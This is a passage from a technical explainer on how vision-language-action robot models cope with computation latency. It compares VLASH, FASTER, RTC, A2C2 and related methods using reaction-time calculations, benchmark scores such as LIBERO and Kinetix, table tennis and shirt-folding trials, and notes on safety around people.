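In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for the average reaction time. A change can happen at any moment in the cycle, so they treat every reaction time between the shortest and the longest as equally likely. The reaction time ranges from L to D + 2L for a waiting robot, and from L to D + L for an asynchronous robot with the same K. The averages differ by only half of L, or 15 ms on the RTX 5090. Continuous execution reduces the average from 296 ms to 46 ms.

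Wen and colleagues calculate how old the images are, on average, when the robot carries out an action based on them. In control steps, the average age is (K − 1)/2 + Δ for both a waiting robot and a lazy one, and (3Δ − 1)/2 with continuous execution, where Δ is the delay. At 50 Hz, with K = 25 and a delay of two steps, the images are on average 280 ms old for the waiting and lazy robots and 50 ms old with continuous execution.

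In the first version's trials with cubes, the robot using VLASH took new images only every 800 ms and needed another 133 ms to switch to the response. It could therefore take up to about 930 ms to react, only slightly less than the roughly 1,010 ms for the robot that waited.

A robot that waits for each computation could react faster by taking images more often. If it carried out only two actions before each computation, its maximum reaction latency on the RTX 5090 would fall from 561 ms to 101 ms, and the asynchronous robot's advantage would shrink from 9.2-fold to 1.7-fold. But the waiting robot would stand still 43% of the time, while the asynchronous robot keeps moving.

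Lu and colleagues compared the reaction times of a waiting robot and an asynchronous one, with both using the shortest execution horizon that an asynchronous robot can sustain. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090 at 30 Hz, with a latency of 80 ms, the average reaction time was 170 ms for the waiting robot and 130 ms for the asynchronous one. If a change occurred at a random moment, the asynchronous robot would react sooner 72% of the time.

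The ratio doesn't account for the extra computation that continuous execution needs. On the H100, the waiting robot runs the model about twice a second and the continuous one about 43 times. A laptop that serves a single robot may have enough spare capacity for this, though it will use more power. On a server shared by several robots, each extra run leaves less computing time for the others.

The control loop also limits reaction speed. Lu and colleagues explain that a robot can start a new action or computation only at a control step. At 50 Hz, the latencies of all three processors in the table round up to two steps, or 40 ms. The maximum reaction time would then be 80 ms for every asynchronous robot and 580 ms for every waiting one, about 7.3 times as long. A robot using the H100 would react no faster than one using the RTX 4090 unless the operator also raised the control rate.

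### Why the published figures range from 11.8 to 30

The first version of the paper put the reduction at up to 17.4-fold. It used the same latency for the RTX 5090 but simpler formulas:

$$\frac{D+L}{L} = \frac{500 + 30.4}{30.4} \approx 17.4$$

The asynchronous robot reacts in time L if the change happens just before it takes new images. Lu and colleagues' analysis shows that this is its shortest reaction time, although the table in the paper gave it as the maximum. The waiting robot takes D + L if the change happens as the arm starts to move, which is nearly its worst case. The first version therefore compared the waiting robot's near-worst case with the asynchronous robot's best case.

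The revised formulas use the worst case for both, which lowers the ratio from 17.4 to 9.2 with the same 30.4 ms. The revised version's headline figure is higher, at 11.8, because it comes from the H100, which wasn't in the first version's table. The robots ran on a laptop processor instead.

MIT News gave a much larger figure in July 2026, reporting that the technique speeds up reactions "more than 30-fold". The team told Live Science that this figure came from an earlier version of the paper, whose tests used longer action sequences and slower hardware, and that 11.8 "may better represent recent practical settings".

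Of the two factors in this explanation, longer sequences raise the ratio by increasing D, but slower hardware lowers it by increasing L. In the first version's table, the reduction drops from 17.4-fold on an RTX 5090 to 8.8-fold on the slower RTX 5070. The longer sequences must therefore account for the whole difference and also offset the effect of the slower hardware.

The first version's formula can produce such a number. If the waiting robot carried out all 50 actions of a π0.5 chunk at 50 Hz, D would be a full second, and the RTX 5090 would give

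$$\frac{1000 + 30.4}{30.4} \approx 33.9$$

This would fit the team's description, since an RTX 5090 is slower than an H100, but it is only a reconstruction. The same calculation gives 28.7 on an RTX 4090. The revised formula would need sequences of about 89 actions to pass 30 on the RTX 5090, and a π0.5 chunk has only 50.

It isn't clear which version of the paper reported the 30-fold reduction. The headline reductions in the November 2025 version, in the revised version and on Tang and colleagues' project page are all smaller, but an intermediate version may have included it. The description of Tang and colleagues' code has a similar number, more than 30 Hz for π0.5 on an RTX 5090, but that is how many times per second the model can run. Without its settings, the 30-fold figure can't be checked or compared with the other reductions.

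Even the 11.8 depends heavily on how the waiting robot is set up. If the robot in the H100 test carried out five actions at a time instead of 25, D would be 100 ms:

$$\frac{100 + 2 \times 23.2}{2 \times 23.2} \approx 3.2$$

Five actions is an ordinary choice, since the team used K = 5 for π0.5 on LIBERO. In this example, the asynchronous robot's reaction latency is still 46 ms, and the ratio has changed only because the robot it is compared with is faster. The latency in milliseconds is therefore a better guide to what a robot can do than the ratio.

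The team told Live Science that VLASH processes new observations 15 to 30 times per second on the robots in the fast games, or once every 33 to 67 ms. If the model runs without gaps, the maximum reaction latency is 67 to 133 ms. This is somewhat longer than the 61 ms in the table, which assumes a single image and software tuned for low latency.

### Delivering the first action sooner

With continuous execution, only a shorter L can make the robot react faster. Lu and colleagues' method, FASTER, shortens the part of L that matters most for a quick response, which is the wait for the first action of a new chunk. The robot can start moving as soon as it has that action, but π0.5 normally refines all 50 actions together and releases none until it has finished ten rounds.

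Lu and colleagues found that the first few actions need less refinement than later ones. The current images largely determine what the arm should do in the next fraction of a second, and the model's early estimates of those actions are already close to final. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model to finish the first action in one round and later actions over more rounds. The program sends each action to the robot as soon as it is ready, while the model continues with the rest. Once the model has finished all the actions the robot will carry out before the next switch, it can skip the remaining rounds.

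The gain from FASTER depends on how much of a model's time goes into refinement. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090, the time to the first action fell from 80 to 62 ms, and the average reaction time from 130 to 112 ms. X-VLA, another model that refines noise, spends more of its time on refinement. Its time to the first action fell from 114 to 45 ms, and its average reaction time from 180 to 78 ms. VLASH doesn't shorten the computation, so a developer could in principle combine it with FASTER, though FASTER as published uses training-time RTC to join its chunks.

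### Table tennis and whack-a-mole

The first version of the VLASH paper used only videos to show π0.5 playing whack-a-mole and rallying with a person at table tennis. It described the rallies as the first between a VLA and a human. The revised version adds scores for both games, which the robot played with movements merged in pairs (q = 2).

| Game (revised version, q = 2) | VLASH | Other methods |
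|---|---|---|
| Table tennis, serves returned | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 for each |
| Whack-a-mole, score | 28.8 | 11.0, 8.6 and 3.2 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the table-tennis result. If VLASH and one of the other methods were equally good, a split as lopsided as 11 to 0 would occur about once in 7,000 such comparisons. VLASH's true success rate is much less certain, because with only 20 serves it could plausibly be anywhere between 32% and 77%.

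A robot that waits while it plans predictably fails at table tennis. A ball at 5 m/s crosses the 2.74 m table in about 550 ms. With the settings listed for the RTX 5090, the robot could take 561 ms to respond, by which time the ball would have gone past. On average it would respond after 296 ms, but it would then have to complete its swing without looking at the ball again.

Reaction latency doesn't explain why the other asynchronous methods failed. Naive switching has the same calculated latency as VLASH, and even RTC, at around twice that, would respond within about an eighth of a second. VLASH differs by planning from where the arm will be when the new plan starts. A racket swung at 1 m/s travels nearly 7 cm, almost half its width, in two control steps at 30 Hz, so a plan made from its old position can miss the ball even if the plan arrives in time. Merging actions increases this error.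 The games are therefore better evidence for the value of state roll-forward and offset training than for the value of the 11.8-fold reduction in latency.

Whack-a-mole gave a similar result, with VLASH scoring 2.6 times as much as the best other method. The robot has to notice which mole has appeared, reach it quickly and stop in the right spot, but it doesn't have to predict a path because a mole stays in one place while it is up. If the robot overshoots, it loses points even if it started promptly, and it has less time for the next mole.

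Lu and colleagues also trained π0.5 to play table tennis, using a racket on a six-joint arm and about 14 minutes of demonstrations. They gave each method 15 trials, awarding one point for a powerful return and half a point for a weak one. The waiting robot failed to respond to the balls. Naive switching and training-time RTC both made contact. They have the same reaction time, but training-time RTC scored moderately higher because it swung more smoothly. FASTER scored highest because the robot started its swing earlier, which gave it more time to turn the racket and build up speed. FASTER's advantage was greatest on a slow RTX 4060, where the model ran only about three times per second.

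This test supports both explanations, because smoother transitions helped when the reaction time stayed the same, and a faster reaction helped further. It also shows that naive switching doesn't make table tennis impossible for π0.5. The 0 of 20 in the VLASH test applies only to that test's combination of robot, serves and doubled speed. The scores from the two studies aren't comparable, because Lu and colleagues did not test VLASH and could control the ball's speed only approximately.

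A single-return rate measures how often the robot returns one served ball. A rally is harder because the arm has to recover from each swing in time for the next ball, and an opponent's shots vary more than test serves. Even if every later ball were as easy as the serve, a robot that had a 55% chance with each one would return three in a row only 17% of the time. The rate also doesn't measure how well the robot places the ball or copes with spin.

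Robots built only for table tennis play at a much higher level. Google DeepMind reported in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) that its robot won 13 of 29 matches against human players. The 11 returns by π0.5 show that a general model can take part in the game at all.

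## Objects and people that move while the model computes

VLASH gives the model the state the robot will be in when it switches to the new chunk of movements, but the camera image still dates from when the computation began. Tang and colleagues write that the future observation is unknown, so the model plans with the arm in its future position and everything else where the image shows it. If someone slides a cup 5 cm along the table while the model computes, the new chunk still sends the arm to the cup's old position.

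With VLASH, a VLA doesn't know exactly what the environment will look like and relies on the robot's position and coming movements. MIT News explains this correctly in its announcement, but an earlier passage in the same article wrongly says that VLASH lets a VLA predict the future state of the robot "and its environment". The article also lists predicting the robot's future observations as work still to be done.

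The team's answer to the problem, as reported by Live Science, is that VLASH processes new observations 15 to 30 times per second and so quickly picks up changes such as a moved object. How well this works depends on the object's speed, v, and the age of the image, T, when the robot acts on it:

$$\text{error} = v \times T$$

At those rates, the oldest image in use is 67 to 133 ms old if the model runs without gaps. The table also includes ages of 200 ms and 900 ms. Images could be up to 900 ms old in the first version's trials with cubes.

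| Object | 67 ms | 133 ms | 200 ms | 900 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow conveyor belt, 0.1 m/s | 0.7 cm | 1.3 cm | 2 cm | 9 cm |
| Reaching hand, 1 m/s | 7 cm | 13 cm | 20 cm | 90 cm |
| Table-tennis ball, 5 m/s | 33 cm | 67 cm | 1 m | 4.5 m |

For slow objects the answer is reasonable, as long as the robot actually takes images that often. The cubes in the trials lay still, so the much older images of them did no harm. Frequent images limit the error but don't remove it. A gripper following an object on a conveyor belt would stay about a centimetre behind it, however many new images arrived.

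For a table-tennis ball, the calculated error is far larger than the racket, yet the robot returned 11 of 20 serves. Offset training may explain part of this, because it pairs each image with the actions the demonstrator took a few steps later, when the ball had already moved. A model trained on recordings of moving objects could therefore learn to aim ahead of an object's position in the image, even though VLASH doesn't explicitly predict the ball's motion. Tang and colleagues didn't test this. This learned aiming would work best for motion that looks the same every time, because a single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving.

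### Moving targets in VLALagBench

Wen and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of how much old images reduce a robot's performance. Their benchmark, VLALagBench, takes tasks from LIBERO and makes the target move at a constant speed along a closed, roughly elliptical path. The simulation keeps running while the model computes, whereas in standard LIBERO it pauses.

They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, a model with openly available weights, on four tasks: dropping a package into a moving basket, setting a bowl down on a moving plate, picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet, and opening a drawer in a moving cabinet. Each success rate comes from 200 simulated attempts. The targets move at 0.001 to 0.2 m/s, and latencies range from 0 to 250 ms. The control loop runs at 20 Hz, and the robot normally carries out K = 5 actions per chunk. All three models were trained on recordings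 in which nothing moved by itself.

When the robot waited for the model and the target was almost motionless, a latency of 200 ms changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a latency of 100 ms cut the success rate for setting the bowl on the plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. The success rate for picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

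Wen and colleagues trace the losses to outdated images and to the pauses. Outdated images matter most when the task needs precision. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 cm in an extra 200 ms, two-thirds of that margin. The basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide, so the same 2 cm hardly matters there. At a latency of 200 ms, the pauses cut π0.5's average speed by 34% as it approached the basket, and the arm fell behind.

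They combine the two causes in a formula that treats latency as if it made the target faster. If $S_0(v)$ is the success rate at target speed v without latency, then the success rate with latency is roughly $S_0(\lambda v)$, where

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{\bar{s}-\bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0} + b\,\frac{I}{K}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average age of the images when the robot acts on them, $\bar{s}_0$ is that age without latency, and I is the number of control steps the robot spends waiting per chunk. The constants a and b measure how sensitive a model is to old images and to pauses. For π0.5 they came out as follows:

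| Task | a (old images) | b (pauses) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop package into moving basket | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Set bowl on moving plate | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Pick up bowl from moving cabinet | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Open drawer in moving cabinet | −0.03 | 1.41 |

Suppose the plate moves at 0.1 m/s and the latency is 100 ms, or two control steps. Without latency, the robot would act on images that are two steps old on average. With this latency, a robot that waits for the model acts on images four steps old and stands still for two steps in every chunk. That gives λ = 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 1.46, so the plate is as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s. An asynchronous robot that still runs five actions per chunk doesn't pause, but its images are just as old, so the equivalent speed is 0.133 m/s. If the model runs continuously, the average age drops to 2.5 steps and the equivalent speed to 0.108 m/s. For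 this task, running the model more often helps much more than removing the pauses. At latencies left out of the fit, the formula's predictions of π0.5's success rate were typically off by 5.7 percentage points.

With asynchronous inference, π0.5 came close to its no-latency success rate on the basket and the drawer, even at a latency of 200 ms. At 0.1 m/s and 200 ms, success with the basket rose from 48.5% to 81.5%. For the plate at 0.125 m/s, a robot running continuously with 50 ms of latency succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for what appears to be a waiting robot with no latency. The continuous robot can do better because it gets a new image at every control step, while the waiting robot runs five actions on each image. At 200 ms, neither form of asynchronous inference consistently recovered the success lost to latency on the plate or on picking up the bowl.

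The computer's location can therefore matter as much as the method. With the plate moving at 0.075 m/s and the best settings for each system, π0.5 succeeded in 95.0% of attempts at the latency of an RTX 4090 reached over WiFi, 84.5% at the latency of a Jetson AGX Thor on the robot, and 41.5% at the latency of a distant cloud server.

The gains also depend on the model. On the basket task, GR00T N1.7's success rate rose only from 30.0% to 32.0%, while π0.5's rose by 33 percentage points. Even without latency, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in only 52% of attempts with a nearly motionless basket, because moving the basket from its usual starting place was enough to cause errors.

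Latency can also hurt models trained on moving objects. Wen and colleagues tested one such model, DynamicVLA, in a second simulator. When the robot waited 240 ms for each chunk, the target speed at which it failed half the time fell from 0.21 to 0.13 m/s for dropping a can into a box, and from 0.080 to 0.047 m/s for picking the can up.

A small test on a real SO-101 arm with MolmoAct2 showed a similar pattern. With a latency of 267 ms and a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s, the arm dropped a small bag into the bowl in two of five attempts when it waited for the model to finish computing, four of five with asynchronous inference, and five of five when the model also ran continuously. Five attempts are too few to measure the size of the effect.

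Wen and colleagues did not test VLASH, and their asynchronous robot skips outdated actions instead of rolling the state forward. Some of their results should still carry over. VLASH removes the pauses, so it should help with the basket and the drawer. It could also avoid a loss unrelated to moving targets. At 250 ms, success with a nearly motionless basket fell from 93.0% to 76.0% with asynchronous inference, but only to 91.0% when the robot waited. The skipping robot used only the later half of each chunk, whereas VLASH uses the first actions and plans them from the right position. The errors with the plate come largely from the plate's own movement, and VLASH's images of the plate are as old as those of any other method with the same latency and schedule.

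### Measuring the robot's state more often

The predicted robot state can also be wrong when something touches the robot unexpectedly. *πR²* (Park and Tulsiani, 2026) measures the state at nearly every control step instead of predicting it. It divides the model's inputs into a fast channel for joint angles, joint torques and fingertip forces, and a slow channel for images and language.

In GR00T N1.7 on an RTX A6000, processing the images and the instruction takes about 60 ms, and the four rounds of refinement take another 80 ms. πR² runs this first part in the background. The action part uses the latest finished result from the background and a fresh measurement of the state, and performs only one round of refinement per run. One round is enough because the model keeps a queue of actions at different stages of refinement. The committed actions at the front are finished, those in the middle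 are partly refined, and those at the end are still noise. Each run finishes the next few actions and adds new noise at the back.

During training, Park and Tulsiani delay the images by a random amount and give the model the length of the delay as an input. On the real robot, the model could respond to a new state measurement every 40 ms, about four times as often as the original.

They tested four tasks that involve a lot of contact, using a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand and 20 attempts per task:

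| Task | Training-time RTC | πR² |
|---|---|---|
| Put a ball in a bowl and move the bowl | 9 | 10 |
| Pull a book from a pile and put it in a basket | 8 | 12 |
| Stand a box up and insert it between books | 10 | 16 |
| Catch a falling book | 5 | 11 |

In total, πR² succeeded in 49 of 80 trials and training-time RTC in 32. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the differences on single tasks are less certain. Force measurements suggest why πR² did better. While pulling out the book, the πR² robot stopped pressing at about 50 newtons. With training-time RTC, the hand reacted late, reached about 120 newtons and dropped the book. VLASH would have the same weakness if it received these force measurements, because what the fingers will touch can't be predicted from its pending actions.

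Park and Tulsiani also simulated a robot hand turning a cube, and delayed the cube's position to imitate old images. At the longest latency, success was 45% with πR² and 19% with training-time RTC. Slightly old information about an object is therefore tolerable when the object rests in the hand and the state is fresh, but it is less likely to be enough when the object is out of reach. Joint angles don't change when a person leans over the table, so a robot using πR² can't respond to the person until the slow channel updates. *RAVEL* (2026) describes a way to shorten that wait by adding a lightweight pathway that gives the action part features of the current image, as well as the current state, without waiting for the large vision-language model.

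### Predicting what the cameras will show

Another option is to predict the image along with the state. *FutureRTC* reports a test of whether the image or the state matters more. The team ran π0.5 on LIBERO with K = 25 and independently varied whether each input came from the start of the computation ("old") or the moment of switching ("new"). The robot always ran the newly computed chunk from its first action.

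| Inputs to π0.5 | Delay of 5 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Old image, old state | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| Old image, new state | 47.2% | 1.9% |
| New image, old state | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| New image, new state | 96.6% | 96.6% |

Correcting only the state, as VLASH does, made almost no difference to π0.5. But this version had no offset training, so the result mainly confirms Tang and colleagues' observation that an ordinary model takes the arm's position from the image. SmolVLA, which receives the state as a vector instead of text, improved from 26.1% to 44.6% with the corrected state at a delay of five steps. The test is also weak evidence about objects that move by themselves, because LIBERO has hardly any. Its images go out of date mainly because the arm and whatever it is holding have moved.

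FutureRTC predicts exactly this kind of change. It starts with state roll-forward, then uses a small network to correct the estimate for the usual difference between commanded and actual movement. A second network predicts the image in the form of the features that the VLA extracts from it, which takes less computation than predicting pixels. If z are the features of the old image, the prediction is

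$$\hat{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\,\mathrm{shift}(z) + \beta\,r$$

The shift moves features to where the arm's pending actions will carry them. The weight α is near 0 for the still background and near 1 for the moving arm. The last term adds new content, r, where the arm uncovers part of the scene, and β determines how much to add.

The two networks add 3.6 ms to the 98.8 ms that π0.5 takes. The average success rate on LIBERO was 94.2% with a delay of five steps and 88.5% with a delay of 20. According to the paper, the method, which predicts from the robot's own movements, may struggle in scenes dominated by "independent external agents".

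*EagleVLA* (2026) also argues that the future robot state used in VLASH doesn't reflect changes in the environment, and that this matters more as latency grows. It instead uses a trained module to predict a representation of the future surroundings directly.

*Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) focuses on objects that move on their own. (A separate paper, also called *Reflex*, speeds up inference by reusing stable visual and language features.) Its model, ReflexVLA, receives two consecutive images from each camera, which show an object's direction and speed. It is also trained to predict the scene's visual features at every step of the coming chunk, which pushes it to learn how scenes develop. FutureRTC instead supplies a predicted image to an already trained model.

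On a simulated conveyor belt, they added the parts one at a time and recorded how often the robot picked up a moving cube and put it in a bin:

| Version | Success | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.8% | 82 ms |
| With prediction of future features | 62.8% | 83 ms |
| With prediction and two images | 71.7% | 125 ms |
| With both and faster software | 73.8% | 65 ms |

The second image raised the success rate even though it made the model 50% slower. Halving the latency afterwards added only 2.1 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Predicting where a steadily moving object is going can matter more than reacting 60 ms sooner.

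Other kinds of motion remained hard. ReflexVLA caught a thrown ball in only 7.3% of simulated attempts, though this was the best result among the seven models tested, and it did worse than the original model at inserting a peg into a rotating socket. It averaged 50.4% over six tasks, against 36.9% for π0.5 and 50.2% for PUMA, a model four times its size also designed for moving objects. On a real arm, ReflexVLA succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at a conveyor-belt task, against 13 for PUMA and two for SmolVLA. Chen and colleagues tested only waiting and naive asynchronous inference, so it isn't known how much their training would add to VLASH.

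### World models and their computing time

A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, often as images or video. Song Han told MIT News that the group wants to extend its work to world action models, which predict future images and actions together. The researchers also told Live Science that VLASH and world models could eventually work together. The combined system could use a predicted image instead of the old one, and still use state roll-forward to estimate the arm's future state.

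Predicting the whole environment can take more computation, which, as Live Science notes, makes a world model less useful when a robot has to react very fast. *Faster-WAM* (2026) cites a published time of 200 ms for one world action model, GE-ACT, to produce 54 actions, although that model used only one round of refinement for the video and five for the actions. Three other models (Fast-WAM, LingBot-VA and Motus) didn't fit as complete systems on a graphics processor with 24 GiB of memory, so the team had to time each model's parts separately.

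A prediction that takes longer to compute also has to reach further ahead. If a world model needed 200 ms before π0.5 could begin its own 103 ms of computation on a laptop, the first action would start 303 ms after the cameras took the image. An object moving at 0.1 m/s travels 3 cm in that time, compared with 1 cm without the world model. The world model would therefore have to predict the object's position to within 1 cm just to do as well as π0.5 using the old image. That is realistic for a box moving at a steady speed on a conveyor belt, but much less so for a person's hand, which can change direction within 303 ms. FutureRTC adds only 3.6 ms because it predicts much less.

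### Robots near people

People are the hardest case for all of these methods, and the published tests of VLASH provide little evidence on how it handles them. The table-tennis trials included a person, but as an opponent, and Tang and colleagues measured how many balls were returned. They report no trial in which someone reaches into the robot's workspace.

Roshni Lulla, co-founder and chief research officer of the Institute for Humane Robotics, who was not involved in the research, told Live Science that reacting sooner is a real benefit, but that "the case for improved safety is unclear to me". She wants to see tests with a person in the room who can change the robot's surroundings. She thinks the results support the claim that VLASH removes a processing bottleneck and preserves what the robot could already do, but not that it is "a meaningful advance in safety or in intelligence".

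A simple calculation supports her caution. Suppose a robot using VLASH is moving its hand at 0.5 m/s when someone puts an arm in the way. In the fast games, the robot might need up to 133 ms to respond, and its hand would travel up to 7 cm in that time. Merging actions in pairs doubles the speed, so the hand would travel up to 13 cm and a collision would involve four times the kinetic energy. With the settings of the first version's cube trials, the robot could take 930 ms to respond, and at 0.5 m/s its hand would travel 47 cm. A robot that stands still while the model computes could take longer, about 1,010 ms, but its hand would travel only 40 cm.

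The first action based on a new image may also be unsafe. If nobody reached across the table in the demonstrations, the model has no example of stopping or moving aside, and sending it images more often doesn't change that. A useful test would therefore record when the robot first changed course, how close it came to the person, and how hard it hit anything.

MIT News suggests emergency response and search and rescue as uses for VLASH, but these are further off. According to Live Science, nobody has tested the method in poor light or smoke, on unstable ground, with damaged cameras or over unreliable communications. The researchers said that its performance there would depend largely on the underlying VLA. Unreliable communications and unstable ground would also affect VLASH directly. A weak connection to a remote computer could make new chunks arrive late. On unstable ground, the whole robot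 can slip while its joints move as commanded. State roll-forward based on joint angles would then give the arm's correct pose relative to the robot's body, but the arm would be in the wrong place relative to its surroundings.

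## How VLASH compares with other methods

Tang and colleagues used Kinetix, a set of two-dimensional physics tasks that include throwing, catching and balancing, to compare VLASH with other ways of handling the delay. In the first version of the paper, they trained small networks to output chunks of eight actions and tested each setting with 1,024 attempts at each of 12 tasks. With a delay of four control steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of attempts, compared with 51.2% for naive switching. The original RTC's success rate also fell quickly as the delay grew.

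These conditions favoured VLASH. Kinetix actions are forces and torques, which a program can't add to a position, so the roll-forward used the simulator to calculate the effect of the pending actions. A real robot has no such model of its own body. The networks also received a list of numbers describing the scene instead of camera images, so the test doesn't show whether a VLA can combine an old image with a newer state.

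The short chunks may also have hurt RTC's performance. The team set K equal to the delay, so at a delay of four steps, each chunk had four committed actions and four free ones. That left no actions in between for RTC's soft mask, which normally keeps a new chunk close to the old plan.

On LIBERO, Tang and colleagues compared VLASH only with a robot that waits. They expected asynchronous methods to behave alike there because little in the scene changes. The table gives the first version's results for π0.5 with K = 5:

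| Delay in control steps | Average success | Control steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the robot waits) | 96.8% | 156.0 |
| 1 | 97.2% | 153.9 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 157.6 |
| 3 | 94.6% | 167.3 |
| 4 | 93.1% | 176.7 |

If each score comes from 2,000 attempts, a common number for LIBERO, differences of up to about one percentage point could be due to chance. VLASH therefore kept its accuracy at delays of one and two steps and lost some at three and four. At four steps, success fell in all four task groups, most in Spatial, from 97.3% to 92.5%.

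Asynchronous methods can be expected to behave alike on LIBERO only when delays are short, if at all. In the FutureRTC test described earlier, π0.5 succeeded in only 46.9% of attempts when it used old inputs with a delay of five steps and K = 25. Tang and colleagues also ran SmolVLA on LIBERO, but they did not compare VLASH with training-time RTC or A2C2.

### An independent comparison of four methods

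Agouzoul filled that gap in May 2026 with a study that began as a bachelor's thesis. It compares VLASH, both forms of RTC, A2C2 and naive switching. The programs released by the original teams needed incompatible software versions, so Agouzoul rebuilt the methods in two shared programs, one for each benchmark. Agouzoul took the settings from the original papers and did not tune them further for each method.

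| | Kinetix | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Network with 310,000 parameters | SmolVLA |
| Chunk length H | 16 or 30 | 50 |
| Actions run per chunk K | As few as the delay allows | 50 |
| Longest delay | 8 or 15 steps | 20 steps |
| Attempts per setting | 2,048 on each of 10 tasks | 10 on each of 40 tasks |

On Kinetix, A2C2 did best at nearly all delays. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, A2C2 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, while naive switching succeeded in fewer than 40%. VLASH beat both forms of RTC at short delays. With chunks of 30 actions, A2C2 again did best, followed by VLASH trained for delays of up to four steps and then training-time RTC. The original RTC was barely better than naive switching at long delays.

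The order changed on LIBERO. These are approximate success rates, averaged over the four task groups:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 61% | 10–12% |
| Original RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time RTC, trained for up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| Training-time RTC, trained for up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, δ_max = 4 | 57–61% | 49% |
| VLASH, δ_max = 8 | 57–61% | 55% |
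| VLASH, δ_max = 16 | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A2C2 led at delays of 4 steps or more. At delays of 4, 8 and 15 steps, it was about ten percentage points ahead of the next-best method, which is more than chance would explain with 400 attempts per setting. At 20 steps, it led the two wider versions of VLASH by only two or three points, which chance could explain.

A2C2 and the original RTC beat the other methods even in the column without delay, where an asynchronous method has nothing to correct. This is probably because they used fresher images. A2C2 takes a new image for every action. Agouzoul's settings list an execution horizon of ten actions for the original RTC, whereas the general test ran 50 from each chunk. If RTC did replan every ten actions, that would explain its lead without delay. Running 50 actions on one image is also hard for any model. In a different study, SmolVLA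 succeeded in 80.1% of LIBERO attempts when it ran five actions at a time.

### What the LIBERO scores assume

The VLASH scores on LIBERO are upper bounds because Agouzoul gave the model the true future state. The other methods had no comparable help.

Agouzoul writes that this follows the VLASH team's LIBERO set-up, citing a comment under issue 10 in the public code repository. If so, the same caveat applies to the 97.2, 97.1, 94.6 and 93.1% that Tang and colleagues reported at delays of one to four steps. It doesn't affect the 96.8% for the waiting robot, which has no future state to predict, or the trials on real robots, where nobody can supply the true future state.

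It is unclear how much the true state helped. Agouzoul also tried using it on Kinetix and found that the scores hardly changed, but called the check inconclusive because the two benchmarks differ so much. The check is also weak because ordinary roll-forward on Kinetix already relies on the simulator and should come close to the true state.

### Training and running costs

The methods differ more in the computation they need for training than for running. On LIBERO, Agouzoul estimated 654 quadrillion operations for VLASH, the same as for ordinary fine-tuning, so it adds no computation for a developer who would fine-tune the model anyway. Training-time RTC took about 1,310 quadrillion operations on top of ordinary fine-tuning, and A2C2's correction network took 315 quadrillion on top of fine-tuning the main model.

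On Kinetix, training-time RTC added 25% to the training needed for the original network, A2C2 added 51%, and VLASH, which was trained from scratch, added 100%.

Training-time RTC avoids the extra computation that the original RTC does on every chunk. On LIBERO, however, it would take about 2.9 million episodes to save as much computation as the training uses, and few robots will ever run that many. Speed is a better reason to train, since the original RTC's extra computation delays every chunk.

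### How wide a range of delays to train for

VLASH was sensitive to δ_max, the largest offset used in training. On Kinetix with chunks of 30 actions, raising δ_max from 4 to 15 improved scores at delays of six steps or more but lowered them by nearly ten percentage points at short delays. The pattern was similar on LIBERO. With δ_max = 4, VLASH's score peaked at about 63% at a delay of four steps and then declined, while the versions trained with δ_max = 8 and 16 stayed within about five points of their starting scores at delays of up to 20 steps.

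The range of offsets used in training hardly affected training-time RTC on Kinetix, even at delays longer than any it was trained on. Agouzoul suggests that changing this range biases what a VLASH model learns, while a model that receives the committed actions can generalize to new delays more easily.

Differences in training may also have contributed. If VLASH draws its offsets evenly, each one appears in a fifth of the examples with δ_max = 4 but in only a sixteenth with δ_max = 15, so the model trains much less on each short delay. Agouzoul's training-time RTC drew short delays more often than long ones, so widening the range had less effect on how often it trained on short ones. It also started from a network that had already trained without delay. Drawing VLASH's offsets in the same way might reduce the trade-off, but Agouzoul didn't test this.

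The trade-off is easy to handle for a robot with one fixed computer, because the developer can measure the latency and train for that delay and slightly more. It matters more when one model must run on different computers. A model trained for both a local RTX 4090 (a delay of 1 step in Agouzoul's estimates) and a slow cloud server (13 steps) would probably lose some accuracy on the RTX 4090.

### Six methods folding T-shirts

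Simulations leave out motors that lag and cameras that deliver images late. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared six asynchronous methods on a real two-armed robot. The team, led by the robot maker Magiclab, used π0.5 to fold three T-shirts of different sizes and colours, each starting randomly crumpled. They tested each method ten times per shirt.

Temporal smoothing blends the end of the old chunk with the start of the new one. Legato trains the model to continue a movement from one chunk to the next.

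| Method | Shirts folded | Average time | Average mismatch at a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legato | 29 of 30 | 74 s | 0.4° |
| VLASH | 28 of 30 | 78 s | 1.0° |
| Temporal smoothing | 23 of 30 | 94 s | 5.7° |
| Training-time RTC | 19 of 30 | 129 s | 3.6° |
| Naive switching | 19 of 30 | 124 s | 8.8° |
| Original RTC | 18 of 30 | 134 s | 6.7° |

The last column shows, for one left-arm joint, how much the action the robot received at a switch differed from the one the old chunk had planned for that moment. VLASH's low value is reassuring because its predicted state leaves out the arm's speed. The joint's highest acceleration with VLASH was also about a tenth of that with naive switching (74 against 744 rad/s²), though each figure comes from a single representative attempt.

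If VLASH and training-time RTC were equally good, a gap as large as 28 to 19 would occur in only about 1 in 100 such comparisons. The one-shirt difference between Legato and VLASH is too small to show which is better.

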